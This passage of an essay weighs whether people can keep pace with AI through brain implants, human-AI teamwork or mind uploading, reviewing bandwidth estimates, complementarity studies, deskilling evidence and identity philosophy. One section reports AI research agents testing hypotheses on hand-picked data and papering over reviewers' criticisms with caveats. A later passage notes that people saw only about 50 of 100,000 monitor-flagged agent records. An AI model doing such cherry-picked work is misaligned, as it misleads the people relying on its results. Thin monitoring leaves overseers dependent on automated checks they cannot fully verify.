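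A more serious complaint is that the measure leaves out most of what a brain does. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argued in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025 that the brain works at more than 10 bits per second, because it also has to control the body continuously. Paradromics, which makes an implant that competes with Neuralink's, estimates that coordinating the joints takes 465 bits per second. The company has an interest in a high number, but somebody with a robotic arm does need a fast connection to move it smoothly. The bookkeeper doesn't choose the angle of each finger joint when she instructs an AI, so the higher speed wouldn't help her with that.

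The estimate also comes from people using their hands, mouths and eyes, so it can't rule out faster internal thought. Jiang accepts this and says only experiments can settle how fast such thought might be. The cube is some evidence against it, because the champion's rate is still about 12 while he studies the cube with his hands idle. But he is memorising, which may be slower than other kinds of thinking.

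Jiang offers an evolutionary reason to doubt that the stream is much faster. Mammal brains have grown several thousandfold in volume over evolution, yet the timing of their electrical rhythms has barely changed. That might be because muscles work at similar speeds in all mammals, and commands too fast for the muscles to carry out would be useless. If so, human thinking developed at roughly the pace of human action. This explanation is plausible, but it isn't a measurement, and it would allow some speeding up.

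### Signals, states and choices

Musk expects far higher rates. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he predicted 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit within five years. A megabit per second is nearly 90,000 times the present cursor record. At one bit per character, it would carry about a million characters of English every second, or roughly two novels, which is more than anyone has to send.

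Jiang separates three quantities that people often call bandwidth. An implant records signals, such as the voltage at each electrode. A decoder extracts states from them, such as "she is about to say *invoice*". The user then confirms a choice, which makes the word something she has said. Adding electrodes can multiply the signals and may make the decoded states more accurate, but neither makes the user decide faster.

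*Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rate so far for any implant. It gives rates of about 10 bits per second for electrodes on the surface of the brain and about 1 for electrodes inside a blood vessel. Paradromics' *Think Fast* presents the result as more than 20 times faster than Neuralink's first reported performance. Paradromics tested its implant by playing tones to sheep and decoding which tones they had heard. This is a fair way to compare hardware, but the sheep weren't choosing anything, so the test didn't measure how fast an animal or a person could give commands.

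The difference between having a word in mind and choosing to send it matters more as decoders improve. A word may be active in the bookkeeper's brain because she is reading it, considering it or has just decided not to say it. If a decoder sent all of these words, her output would rise, but it could also reveal opinions of her clients that she meant to keep private. Requiring her to confirm each word would protect her privacy but slow her down.

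Prediction can relieve some of this. Suppose an AI drafts four replies to a client, each a hundred words long, and she picks one. Her choice carries only two bits of information, but it sends a hundred words. Neuralink has tried something similar with Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI. A man who can neither move nor speak gives a command in his thoughts, and Grok carries it out on his computer. CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that he also phoned his wife with a synthetic voice in the same tests. It notes that these are prototypes and that the company has published no detailed data on their speed or reliability. The implant matters greatly to him because he cannot speak, but the bookkeeper can give Grok the same command aloud. As AI gets better at acting on short instructions, she needs less bandwidth.

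Supporters of merging might reply that people lose most of their thoughts when they put them into words, and that an implant could send the original thoughts instead. This reply has some merit, because thought is more than silent speech. Xie and Alanwar point out that people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language, can still do algebra and reason about what others believe.

But the same paper gives a reason to expect that the receiver would struggle to understand a raw thought. A word works like an entry number in a catalogue that speaker and listener both own. "Car" takes a few bytes to send, while a photograph of a car takes a few hundred thousand, because the listener supplies the rest from memory. People's catalogues also differ. When researchers asked 100 people about common nouns such as "penguin", they found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for each.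 A raw thought about penguins would therefore need translating before another brain or an AI could make sense of it. AI might learn to translate it, but until someone tries, nobody knows how much it would convey beyond a sentence and a sketch.

### What a faster connection would save

Suppose the bookkeeper spends seven minutes deciding how to record a batch of invoices and three minutes entering her decisions. An implant with a perfect interface would eliminate the three minutes, so the job would take seven minutes instead of ten, making her 10/7, or 1.43, times faster. No further improvement in the implant could help, because she would still need seven minutes to decide. The same arithmetic limits a slow brain joined to a fast machine.

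| Share of time spent entering commands | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times |
| 30% | 1.43 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

The table shows why an implant can transform a paralysed person's life and do little for most other people. Someone who spells out messages letter by letter may spend 90% of her time entering text, so she could become ten times faster. A healthy person can already type or speak, and often plans the next sentence while typing, in which case removing the typing saves even less time than the table suggests.

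The calculation assumes that she works the same way afterwards, but slow entry can stop people from trying things. An architect who could change a drawing as fast as she thought of a change might look at fifty designs instead of five and end up with a better building, which a measure of speed would not capture. She would still have to judge each design, though, and AI that draws what she describes already offers much of this gain.

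A speed-up of 1.43 would be worth paying for in a new keyboard, but it is a small benefit for the risks of brain surgery, which include bleeding and infection. It also wouldn't let anyone keep pace with a machine that works thousands of times faster.

### Writing into the brain

Implants can also send signals into the brain, but this would probably do little to help someone supervise AI, because her senses already take in far more than she can use. According to estimates collected by Xie and Alanwar, about a million nerve fibres leave each eye, carrying roughly ten million bits per second, while reading uses at most 45. Her reading speed is limited by how fast she can understand the page. An implant with a thousand electrodes would also have far fewer channels into her brain than her eyes do.

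A brain implant is valuable when it can bypass eyes or nerves that don't work. Electrical stimulation of the brain's touch area can make a paralysed person feel pressure on a robotic hand. In 2021, Sharlene Flesher and colleagues tested this with a man who controlled a robotic arm through an implant. His typical time to pick up and move an object fell from about 21 seconds to about 10 when he could feel what he was gripping. This is one of the clearest cases in which sending information into the brain has improved what somebody could do.

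Artificial vision is further behind. In 2021, Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported that a blind woman with 96 electrodes in her visual cortex saw spots of light and could recognise some letters made of them. Neuralink has tested a visual implant in a blind cat but has not yet started its human trial. These devices aim to restore a rough version of lost sight, and none has given anyone better vision than a healthy eye does.

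Stimulation can also improve or impair memory. Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) worked with 25 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Software detected when a patient was likely to forget a word and triggered stimulation of part of the temporal lobe. The patients recalled about 15% more words. In 2016, Joshua Jacobs and colleagues had stimulated the hippocampus and a neighbouring region, both essential for memory, and made recall worse. The effect therefore depends on where and when the brain is stimulated. The improvement in the 2018 study was modest and limited to learning word lists, in people with epilepsy, and the stimulation did not supply any new information.

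Some advocates hope an implant could load a whole skill at once. Jiang considers what it would take to copy piano playing from one person to another. The pattern in the pianist's brain fits her own hands, muscles, hearing and the mistakes she has learned to correct. In another person, it would send commands to fingers of a different length and strength. A learner becomes a pianist by making errors, hearing them and adjusting until brain, hands and instrument work together. Brain stimulation might speed up this learning by giving clearer feedback, but the learner would still have to practise.

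Experiments with monkeys suggest that the brain also limits how fast a skill can change. In 2014, Patrick Sadtler and colleagues had monkeys move a cursor through a brain implant, then altered the decoder so that moving it required different brain activity. The monkeys adapted within hours when they could use patterns of activity they already produced, but mostly failed that day when they needed patterns outside their usual range. Later work found that monkeys could learn such patterns with several days of practice. An implant that required a wholly new way of thinking might therefore need prolonged training, however good its electrodes were.

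Facts might be easier to load than skills because they don't depend on the learner's body. Jiang leaves that possibility open, but no experiment has yet written a specific new fact into a person's brain. The bookkeeper can already look up the date of a battle in a few seconds. An implant would help her more if it could also supply the understanding that makes a fact useful, such as why a supplier's invoices look wrong this month. Nobody has identified a pattern of brain activity that an implant could copy to provide that understanding.

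## Whether a person still improves a machine's work

Few people have brain implants, but most American adults already use AI by typing and talking to it, and researchers have measured the results. These results are relevant to merging because if a bookkeeper adds nothing to a machine's work when she has plenty of time to read its answers, a faster connection probably won't help her add anything.

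AI may make a worker better at her job even if she doesn't improve the AI's work. A person and an AI have *complementarity* when they do better together than either does alone. Without it, an employer who could run the AI by itself would need some reason other than good results to keep paying her.

### When a second opinion helps

Suppose the bookkeeper and an AI each judge whether an invoice is genuine. The AI is right 90% of the time and she is right 70% of the time. Their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong. Out of 100 invoices, on average, both will be right about 63, only the AI will be right about 27, only she will be right about 7, and both will be wrong about 3.

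They therefore disagree about 34 invoices. If the firm always uses the AI's answer, it gets 27 of those right. To improve on that, she has to pick the right answer for more than 27 of the 34 (about 79%). If she always picked correctly, the firm would get 97 invoices right instead of 90.

More generally, if the AI is right with probability a and she is right with probability h,

share of disagreements she must settle correctly = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

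greatest possible gain = h(1 − a).

| AI's accuracy | How often they disagree | Share she must settle correctly | Greatest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34% | 79% | 7 points |
| 95% | 32% | 89% | 3.5 points |
| 99% | 30% | 98% | 0.7 points |

She can still improve the results if she leaves most disagreements to the AI. The firm gets one more invoice right each time she overrules it correctly and one fewer each time she overrules it wrongly, so she helps if more than half of her corrections are right. If she overrules it about four suppliers she knows well and is right about three of them, the firm gets 92 invoices right. But against an AI that is right 99% of the time, she is wrong in about 98% of their disagreements, and she has to recognise the roughly 2% in which she is right.

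A human reviewer also helps more when her errors are independent of the AI's. A forgery that the AI misses may also fool her, so she can correct fewer of its mistakes. If she can phone the supplier and the AI can't, she might catch all of them. A person with information the machine lacks can remain useful for a long time, though firms have an incentive to give the machine that information.

### Chess teams

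Chess players have tried working with computers for longer than almost anyone. In 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players used computers. It ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, so the machines seem to have removed much of his advantage.

In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament in which entrants could use any help they liked. Several grandmasters entered with computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers. They were good at getting the programs to examine the right positions and at deciding which advice to trust. Kasparov concluded that weak players using computers with a good method could beat a strong computer alone, as well as stronger players using computers with a worse method. Sebastian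 Krakowski and colleagues later compared tournaments for people, for chess engines, and for people paired with engines. They found that being good at ordinary chess didn't make people better at playing with an engine.

It is hard to say when people stopped improving on chess engines' play. Kevin Kelly wrote in *Wired* that at a 2014 freestyle event, teams of people and engines won 53 games and engines alone won 42. This might mean people helped for longer than the ten years Alexander gives, but if those games were against each other, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about three times in ten. Engines have become much stronger since. In top correspondence chess, where players may consult engines for days, nearly all games are now draws, so players have little room to show an improvement.

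This evidence is poor, though people cite it often. The tournaments were small, the entrants chose their own partners and computers, and a team might have won because it had faster hardware. Still, it seems clear that people could help for some years after machines beat them, and that they helped less as the engines improved.

### What happens on average

Controlled experiments are better evidence. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People did 0.64 standard deviations better with AI than without it, which means a typical person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

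The results depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone when people were better, but adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone reached 55%, and people who saw the AI's answer reached 69%. When the same researchers tested bird photographs, the AI scored 73%, people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

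If the hotel-review errors were independent, the 69% figure would mean that people settled about 60% of their disagreements with the AI correctly. That is better than guessing, but they would have needed to settle 69% of those disagreements correctly to match the AI.

Combining people and AI led to losses when the task was to choose among fixed options, and to a small gain when it was to create something, such as a text or an image. The gain was based on only 34 measurements and may have been due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job, as most workplaces would do with two colleagues.

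These findings might be out of date, because most of the AI in those experiments was far simpler than today's. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore examined experiments with generative AI, which produces text and images, in 420 papers up to October 2026. The results were similar. People did better with AI than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Dividing the work between them was associated with better results, though the experiments that did so may have differed in other ways.

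The second figure is less certain than it may seem from the number of papers, because only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone. When the researchers left out eight apparent outliers, the loss shrank to 0.20. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small checks by the researchers. The comparison is slightly unfair to the teams, because whichever side did better alone may have been partly lucky, and an employer doesn't always know in advance which side will do better. Still, two sets of experiments with little overlap gave results in the same direction.

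### Doctors, forecasters, writers and programmers

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Access to the model barely improved the doctors' scores, even though it outperformed them. To benefit, they had to know when to trust its answers, and the trial didn't establish why they so often failed to.

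Cancer screening looks more encouraging. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial doesn't show that the radiologists improved on the AI's work, because no group had its scans read by AI alone.

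People often accept an AI's mistakes. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers had planted far more errors than a real product would make. In a separate study, wrong advice misled doctors about as much when it was attributed to a human expert, so the problem may be how people take advice in general.

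A person can improve an AI's forecast without overruling it, because two numerical forecasts can be averaged. Suppose the AI's average squared error is 1, the bookkeeper's is 4, and their errors are unrelated. If the firm gives the AI's forecast four times the weight of hers, the average squared error falls to 0.8, a fifth less than the AI's alone, even though she is a much worse forecaster. If her squared error were 99 times the AI's, even the best weighting would reduce the error by only 1%. She also has to make her forecast before she sees the AI's, or it will no longer be independent.

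Experiments show that AI helps forecasters, but they provide less evidence about whether people improve on the AI's own forecasts. In a study of 991 people published in 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that people using a capable AI assistant made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate than those of people using a weaker assistant that gave no numerical forecasts. This comparison doesn't show how much people improved on the capable assistant's own predictions.

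In creative work, including writing, people and AI are more evenly matched. Niklas Holzner and colleagues pooled 28 studies in 2025 and found no clear difference in creativity between people and generative AI. People who worked with AI did somewhat better than people without it, but their ideas were much more alike. An advertising agency might therefore gain from using AI while advertising as a whole became duller. At the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that one employee working with AI in place of a colleague developed product ideas about as good as those of two employees without it.

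Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a 26% productivity gain from AI in programming, but results vary widely. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. AI made them 19% slower, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. When METR tried again with newer tools, AI seemed to speed programmers up, but the estimate was unreliable because many didn't want to do their tasks without AI.

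These figures compare programmers with and without AI, so they don't measure what the programmer adds. Where AI writes most of the code, the programmer's main contribution may be checking it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. That makes reviewers valuable for now but also gives the company a strong reason to automate reviewing.

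### How much research AI does

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its own research and engineering AI already does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish such figures so outsiders can follow the pace of development. Its index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any person. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning that it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

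By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work was fully autonomous.

To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff did each task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI's work, and that no standard method exists. The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change, because a task counts in full once it crosses from AL3 to AL4, however small the step. The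 index records who does the work but not whether the supervisor improves it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) do research with little human help. They gave the research questions of two unpublished papers to two agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one question to each. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computers for experiments. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference. On a six-point scale, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

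The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents also proposed hypotheses similar to the original authors'. But they tested the hypotheses on small or hand-picked sets of data, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out serious weaknesses, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing course.

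An experienced researcher might have told the AI agents on the first day that the data were too limited to settle anything. This suggests that people and machines could complement each other, with people judging what is worth trying and machines doing the work. However, Kirgis and colleagues didn't test a mixed team, so we can only guess how much a person would have added. They studied only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when one test was repeated with it, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

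Both findings can be true. Much of AI development is engineering, which Claude can lead, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of it depends on open-ended research. People may also lose their advantage in judgement. According to gentic.news, Anthropic reported in June that its best model chose a better next step than the human researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This second-hand summary deserves caution because it doesn't explain who decided which step was better, but it concerns the skill that the agents in the two-paper test lacked.

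### Losing the skill to check

A person can correct a machine only if she keeps enough skill to notice its mistakes. If the bookkeeper's accuracy fell from 70% to 60%, she would have to settle about 86% of her disagreements with the AI correctly, instead of 79%, just to match the AI's own 90% accuracy.

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in 2025. According to Sánchez's summary, in the three months before the centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the examinations they did without AI.

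This might mean that the doctors had come to rely on the AI to look for them. But the study didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the patients or the season may have differed. It covered 1,443 examinations, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, but a larger sample wouldn't rule out the other explanations.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

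| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers allowed for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse at the end than at the start.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers tested them without it, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on it much, since it didn't help them find more growths. If so, their results are weak evidence about people who do rely on AI, the case that matters most if the machines keep improving.

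Beginners face a different danger, because they may never acquire the skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students mathematics practice with or without AI. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems, but 17% worse in a later exam without it than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The outcome therefore depends on how people use AI. A school can choose the version that gives hints, even though it is slower. A firm that needs the work done quickly has less reason to, particularly if it expects the trainee to leave.

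Losing some skills does little harm. Few accountants can still add long columns of figures as fast as their predecessors, but calculators rarely fail in ways that only mental arithmetic would reveal. The loss is more serious when the AI makes errors that a trained person could catch, or when people have to work without it after a power cut. Losing skills would also undermine any plan that relies on human supervisors, because future supervisors would have to come from today's trainees.

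### Goals, responsibility and consent

One reply to all these experiments is that they measure the wrong thing. Researchers decide beforehand what counts as a right answer, but outside the laboratory somebody has to choose the aim. A surgeon may know better than her patient which operation will add more years to his life, but that knowledge can't determine how many of those years he should be willing to give up to avoid pain.

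This is a strong reply about goals, but it protects fewer jobs than it seems to, because stating a goal takes much less work than achieving it. The owner of the building firm doesn't need a bookkeeper to tell an AI that he would rather pay a little more tax than argue with the tax office. According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes one future in which people still set the direction, but companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more.

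Responsibility is a weaker reason to keep a person in the job. Clients and courts want someone to answer for a mistake, and a machine can't be ashamed or go to prison. But a person's signature guards against errors only if the signer can tell when to refuse. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable either for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation or for ignoring a right one. If the bookkeeper is wrong in 98% of her disagreements with the AI, her employer will soon tell her to stop overruling it, and she would then be paid mainly to take the blame. The law could instead make the AI's developer or the firm pay for errors, so that clients are compensated without anyone having to sign each invoice.

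People can also remain formally responsible while checking very little of the work. Mint reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week, and people saw about 50 of those. This may be a sensible use of the reviewers' time, but it relies on the monitors being right about the rest.

Consent is different, because better predictions can't replace it. Even if an AI predicted with perfect accuracy that a patient would agree to an operation, the patient wouldn't yet have agreed. The same is true of a town deciding whether to let a company build a data centre on its common. People don't need to be cleverer than a machine to keep the right to refuse. But nobody pays a patient for his consent, so consent can't replace the bookkeeper's wage. It also protects people only where the law requires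 someone to ask them and accept a refusal.

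## Copying a mind into a computer

A brain implant would leave the bookkeeper with a slow brain attached to a fast machine. If engineers could copy her mind into a computer, the copy would not be limited by her brain's speed, and it could run faster as computers improved. Of the proposed forms of merging, this is the most complete and the furthest from working.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulations from emulations. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain, while an emulation also produces them through the same internal processes. A chatbot trained on the bookkeeper's diary might write just as she does, but if her sister asked about a childhood holiday the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would remember the holiday or report that it had forgotten.

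Many projects that sound like mind copying aim only to simulate the brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will spend five years collecting. Such a model could predict brain activity well without containing anyone's memories.

### From a brain to a program

To emulate the bookkeeper, engineers would have to preserve her brain, scan it, reconstruct its wiring, infer how each connection behaves, run the resulting model and test it against her.

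Companies already advertise the preservation step. In 2018 a team led by Robert McIntyre won a prize for preserving a pig's brain so well that its connections stayed visible under an electron microscope. McIntyre co-founded Nectome, which hopes to do the same for people. That year Altman paid Nectome a $10,000 deposit to join its waiting list, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife*, and told MIT Technology Review, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud." Nobody can upload a brain, and the deposit only reserved a place in line for preservation, although The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* describes Altman as having signed up to have his brain uploaded when he dies.

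No one knows whether preservation keeps enough of a person. Formosa Deportiva cites a survey of more than 300 US physicians, whose median estimate was a 25.5% chance that preservation could retain the information needed for a later revival. Few physicians study brain wiring, so that estimate is little more than an educated guess.

To scan a brain, technicians harden it with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and image every slice. This destroys the brain. The MICrONS Consortium (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, scanned about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain this way. The researchers first recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. They then cut the tissue into almost 28,000 slices over twelve days, with people standing by in shifts in case the machine ruined several in a row.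 Five microscopes took about six months to image the slices and produced 2 petabytes of data.

The block contains more than 200,000 cells. Zanichelli and colleagues counted about 120,000 neurons among them, and software found 523 million synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal each other. A comparable block of human brain has about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses, according to Scientific American's *Biggest Brain Map Ever Shows Mouse Neurons in Stunning Detail*.

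To reconstruct the wiring, software traces each nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people correct the places where it has fused two cells or cut one in half. These corrections took 33 person-years for the fruit fly's brain. In the human block, experts needed more than three and a half hours to check each neuron, and the first release included only 104 checked neurons.

| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Share scanned finely enough to see synapses | What models can do |
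|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 (whole body) | All | Crawl towards a chemical |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | All | Predict responses in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 0.2% | Imitate patches of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% | Run at full size with approximate wiring |

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. At the mouse project's pace, a million microscopes would take three years to scan it, and the images would fill 2.4 million petabytes. Checking 86 billion neurons at three and a half hours each would take 150 million people a year.

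In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a charity that funds medical research, estimated that mapping one mouse brain could take 17 years and cost at least $7 billion in proofreading alone. *Building Brains on a Computer*, published by Asimov Press, argues that new methods could do it in about five years for $100 million. Researchers can now expand tissue to twenty times its normal size, so that light microscopes can trace the wiring, and make each neuron glow in its own colour. AI does much of the proofreading. At the same price per cubic millimetre, a human brain would cost roughly $300 billion. A rich country could afford that, but nobody has yet mapped even a mouse brain at that price.

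### What a wiring map leaves out

A complete map would show which neurons connect and at how many points. It would not directly show how strong each signal is, how the connection changes with learning, or what happens when the brain releases a chemical that alters whole circuits at once. Most maps also miss many of the direct electrical links between cells. Zanichelli and colleagues say nobody knows which of these details an emulation needs. If the bookkeeper's memories depend on details that the scan missed, the copy could fail to remember her wedding even if its neurons were connected in the same way as hers.

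Researchers can fill some gaps by recording a living brain before they scan it. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes an artificial neural network trained on recordings of how the MICrONS mouse's neurons responded to videos. In people, though, the best probes have recorded only about a hundred neurons at once from a single insertion, during surgery. Engineers would have to infer how the rest of the brain's 86 billion neurons behave from their structure, using rules they had worked out in small animals.

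In 2024 Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the review, and his colleagues used such inference to turn the fruit fly's map into a working model. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, fires when the total reaches a threshold and then resets. The more synapses there are between two neurons, the stronger the signal. Whether the sending neuron excites or inhibits the other depends on which chemical it is predicted to release. The researchers adjusted one number, the strength assigned to every synapse, so that sensing sugar would activate the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. Of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, 91% were correct.

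That is impressive for so crude a model, in which every neuron has the same threshold and none fires until something stimulates it. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and showed a virtual fly walking, cleaning its head, turning towards a smell and eating. Troitsky Variant's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in a Russian science newspaper, cautions that engineers had added a good deal around the wiring. The 2024 model took only the connections and the number of contacts from the map. Researchers had predicted everything else or set it to one value for the whole brain.

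Computing power is a smaller obstacle than data. Researchers have run a network of 86 billion model neurons on a cluster of graphics chips, but without a synapse-by-synapse map to build from, they could not reproduce a particular person's brain. Testing an emulation may be harder. The field has no agreed standard for judging an emulation's accuracy, and a destructive scan leaves no original to compare it with, so engineers would have to record the bookkeeper thoroughly beforehand. Her family could say whether the program seemed like her, but a good simulation might pass that test too.

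The Asimov Press essay predicts that its readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within a few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate. Slow progress in simulating the worm *C. elegans* is a reason for caution. Biologists published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, but a leading model from 2024 includes only 136 of them and reproduces one behaviour, a zigzag crawl towards a chemical.

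### Whether the copy would be her

Suppose the copying works, and after the bookkeeper dies, a program starts up that remembers her wedding, worries about her father and is certain that it is her. If the program is wrong, she has paid for a replacement that may comfort her family but doesn't benefit her.

Suppose a scanner could copy a woman's mind into a computer without harming her. She would walk out of the clinic while the program ran inside it. If somebody then offered to kill her, on the grounds that the program was safe, she would refuse. The philosopher David Chalmers sets out the worrying inference in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). If the program isn't her while she is alive, it is hard to see how it would be her if the scan had killed her.

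Derek Parfit thought that what matters is that a person's memories, intentions and character continue, which they can do without identity. Some people live with half a brain, and in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagined surgeons moving each half of a person's brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with the same memories and character. If this happened to the bookkeeper, they couldn't both be her, because they are two people, and neither would have the better claim. Yet if only one half had survived the operation, she would have counted that as living on, and it can hardly be as bad as death if the other half survives too. Parfit thought the cause of the continuity didn't matter either, much as a blind person wouldn't mind if restored sight came from an artificial eye.

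The best reply is that each person in Parfit's example has half of her living brain, whereas the program has none of it. Someone can accept all he says about the divided brain and still think that a destructive scan kills the person and produces an excellent imitation. His view is also hard to live by, because once outside the clinic, the bookkeeper would have to regard her own death that afternoon as only the loss of a few hours' memories.

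Chalmers thinks a gradual change would be safer than a sudden one. If surgeons replaced 1% of a woman's brain each month with electronics that did exactly what the old cells did, no brain tissue would remain after 100 months. But she would have gone to work, church and hockey throughout, and no month would stand out as the one in which she died. Chalmers also doubts that her consciousness would disappear along the way. He finds it hard to believe that it would fade slowly, leaving her badly mistaken about her own experience while she reasoned perfectly well, or that one tiny replacement would suddenly end it.

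But small steps can add up to a large change, just as removing one grain at a time eventually removes a heap of sand. We couldn't rely on her own reports, because electronics that did exactly what her neurons did would make her say she felt fine whether or not she felt anything. Chalmers can only argue that a slow fading of consciousness would be strange, which is a reason to doubt it would happen but not a proof that it wouldn't.

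The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that even a perfect copy would be the same person. In *Artificial You* (2019), she objects to treating the mind as a program. A program in the abstract is like an equation, which has no location and causes nothing, while a person is somewhere in particular and makes things happen. People also follow a continuous path through space, and sending data from a scanner to a server doesn't move anyone along one.

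A defender can answer that the bookkeeper is a running process, not an abstract program, and that a process can continue when its material changes. A chess game started on a board and finished by post is still the same game. This is a good answer as long as only one copy runs, but two running copies raise the same problem as the divided brain.

Schneider also thinks it is too early to say whether electronics can be conscious. If they can't, the copy would have no experiences and so could not be the bookkeeper.

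The weight these doubts deserve depends on what a person gives up. For someone about to die, a copy that might be her could be worth the money. A healthy woman who had herself copied to keep up with AI would trade a life she certainly has for one that may belong to someone else or to no one.

### What would be left of her way of life

If the copy is the same person as the bookkeeper, the bookkeeper could build chairs in a virtual garage, play hockey against other copies and sing in a virtual church, provided the copy had the time, which would depend on how it paid for its computer.

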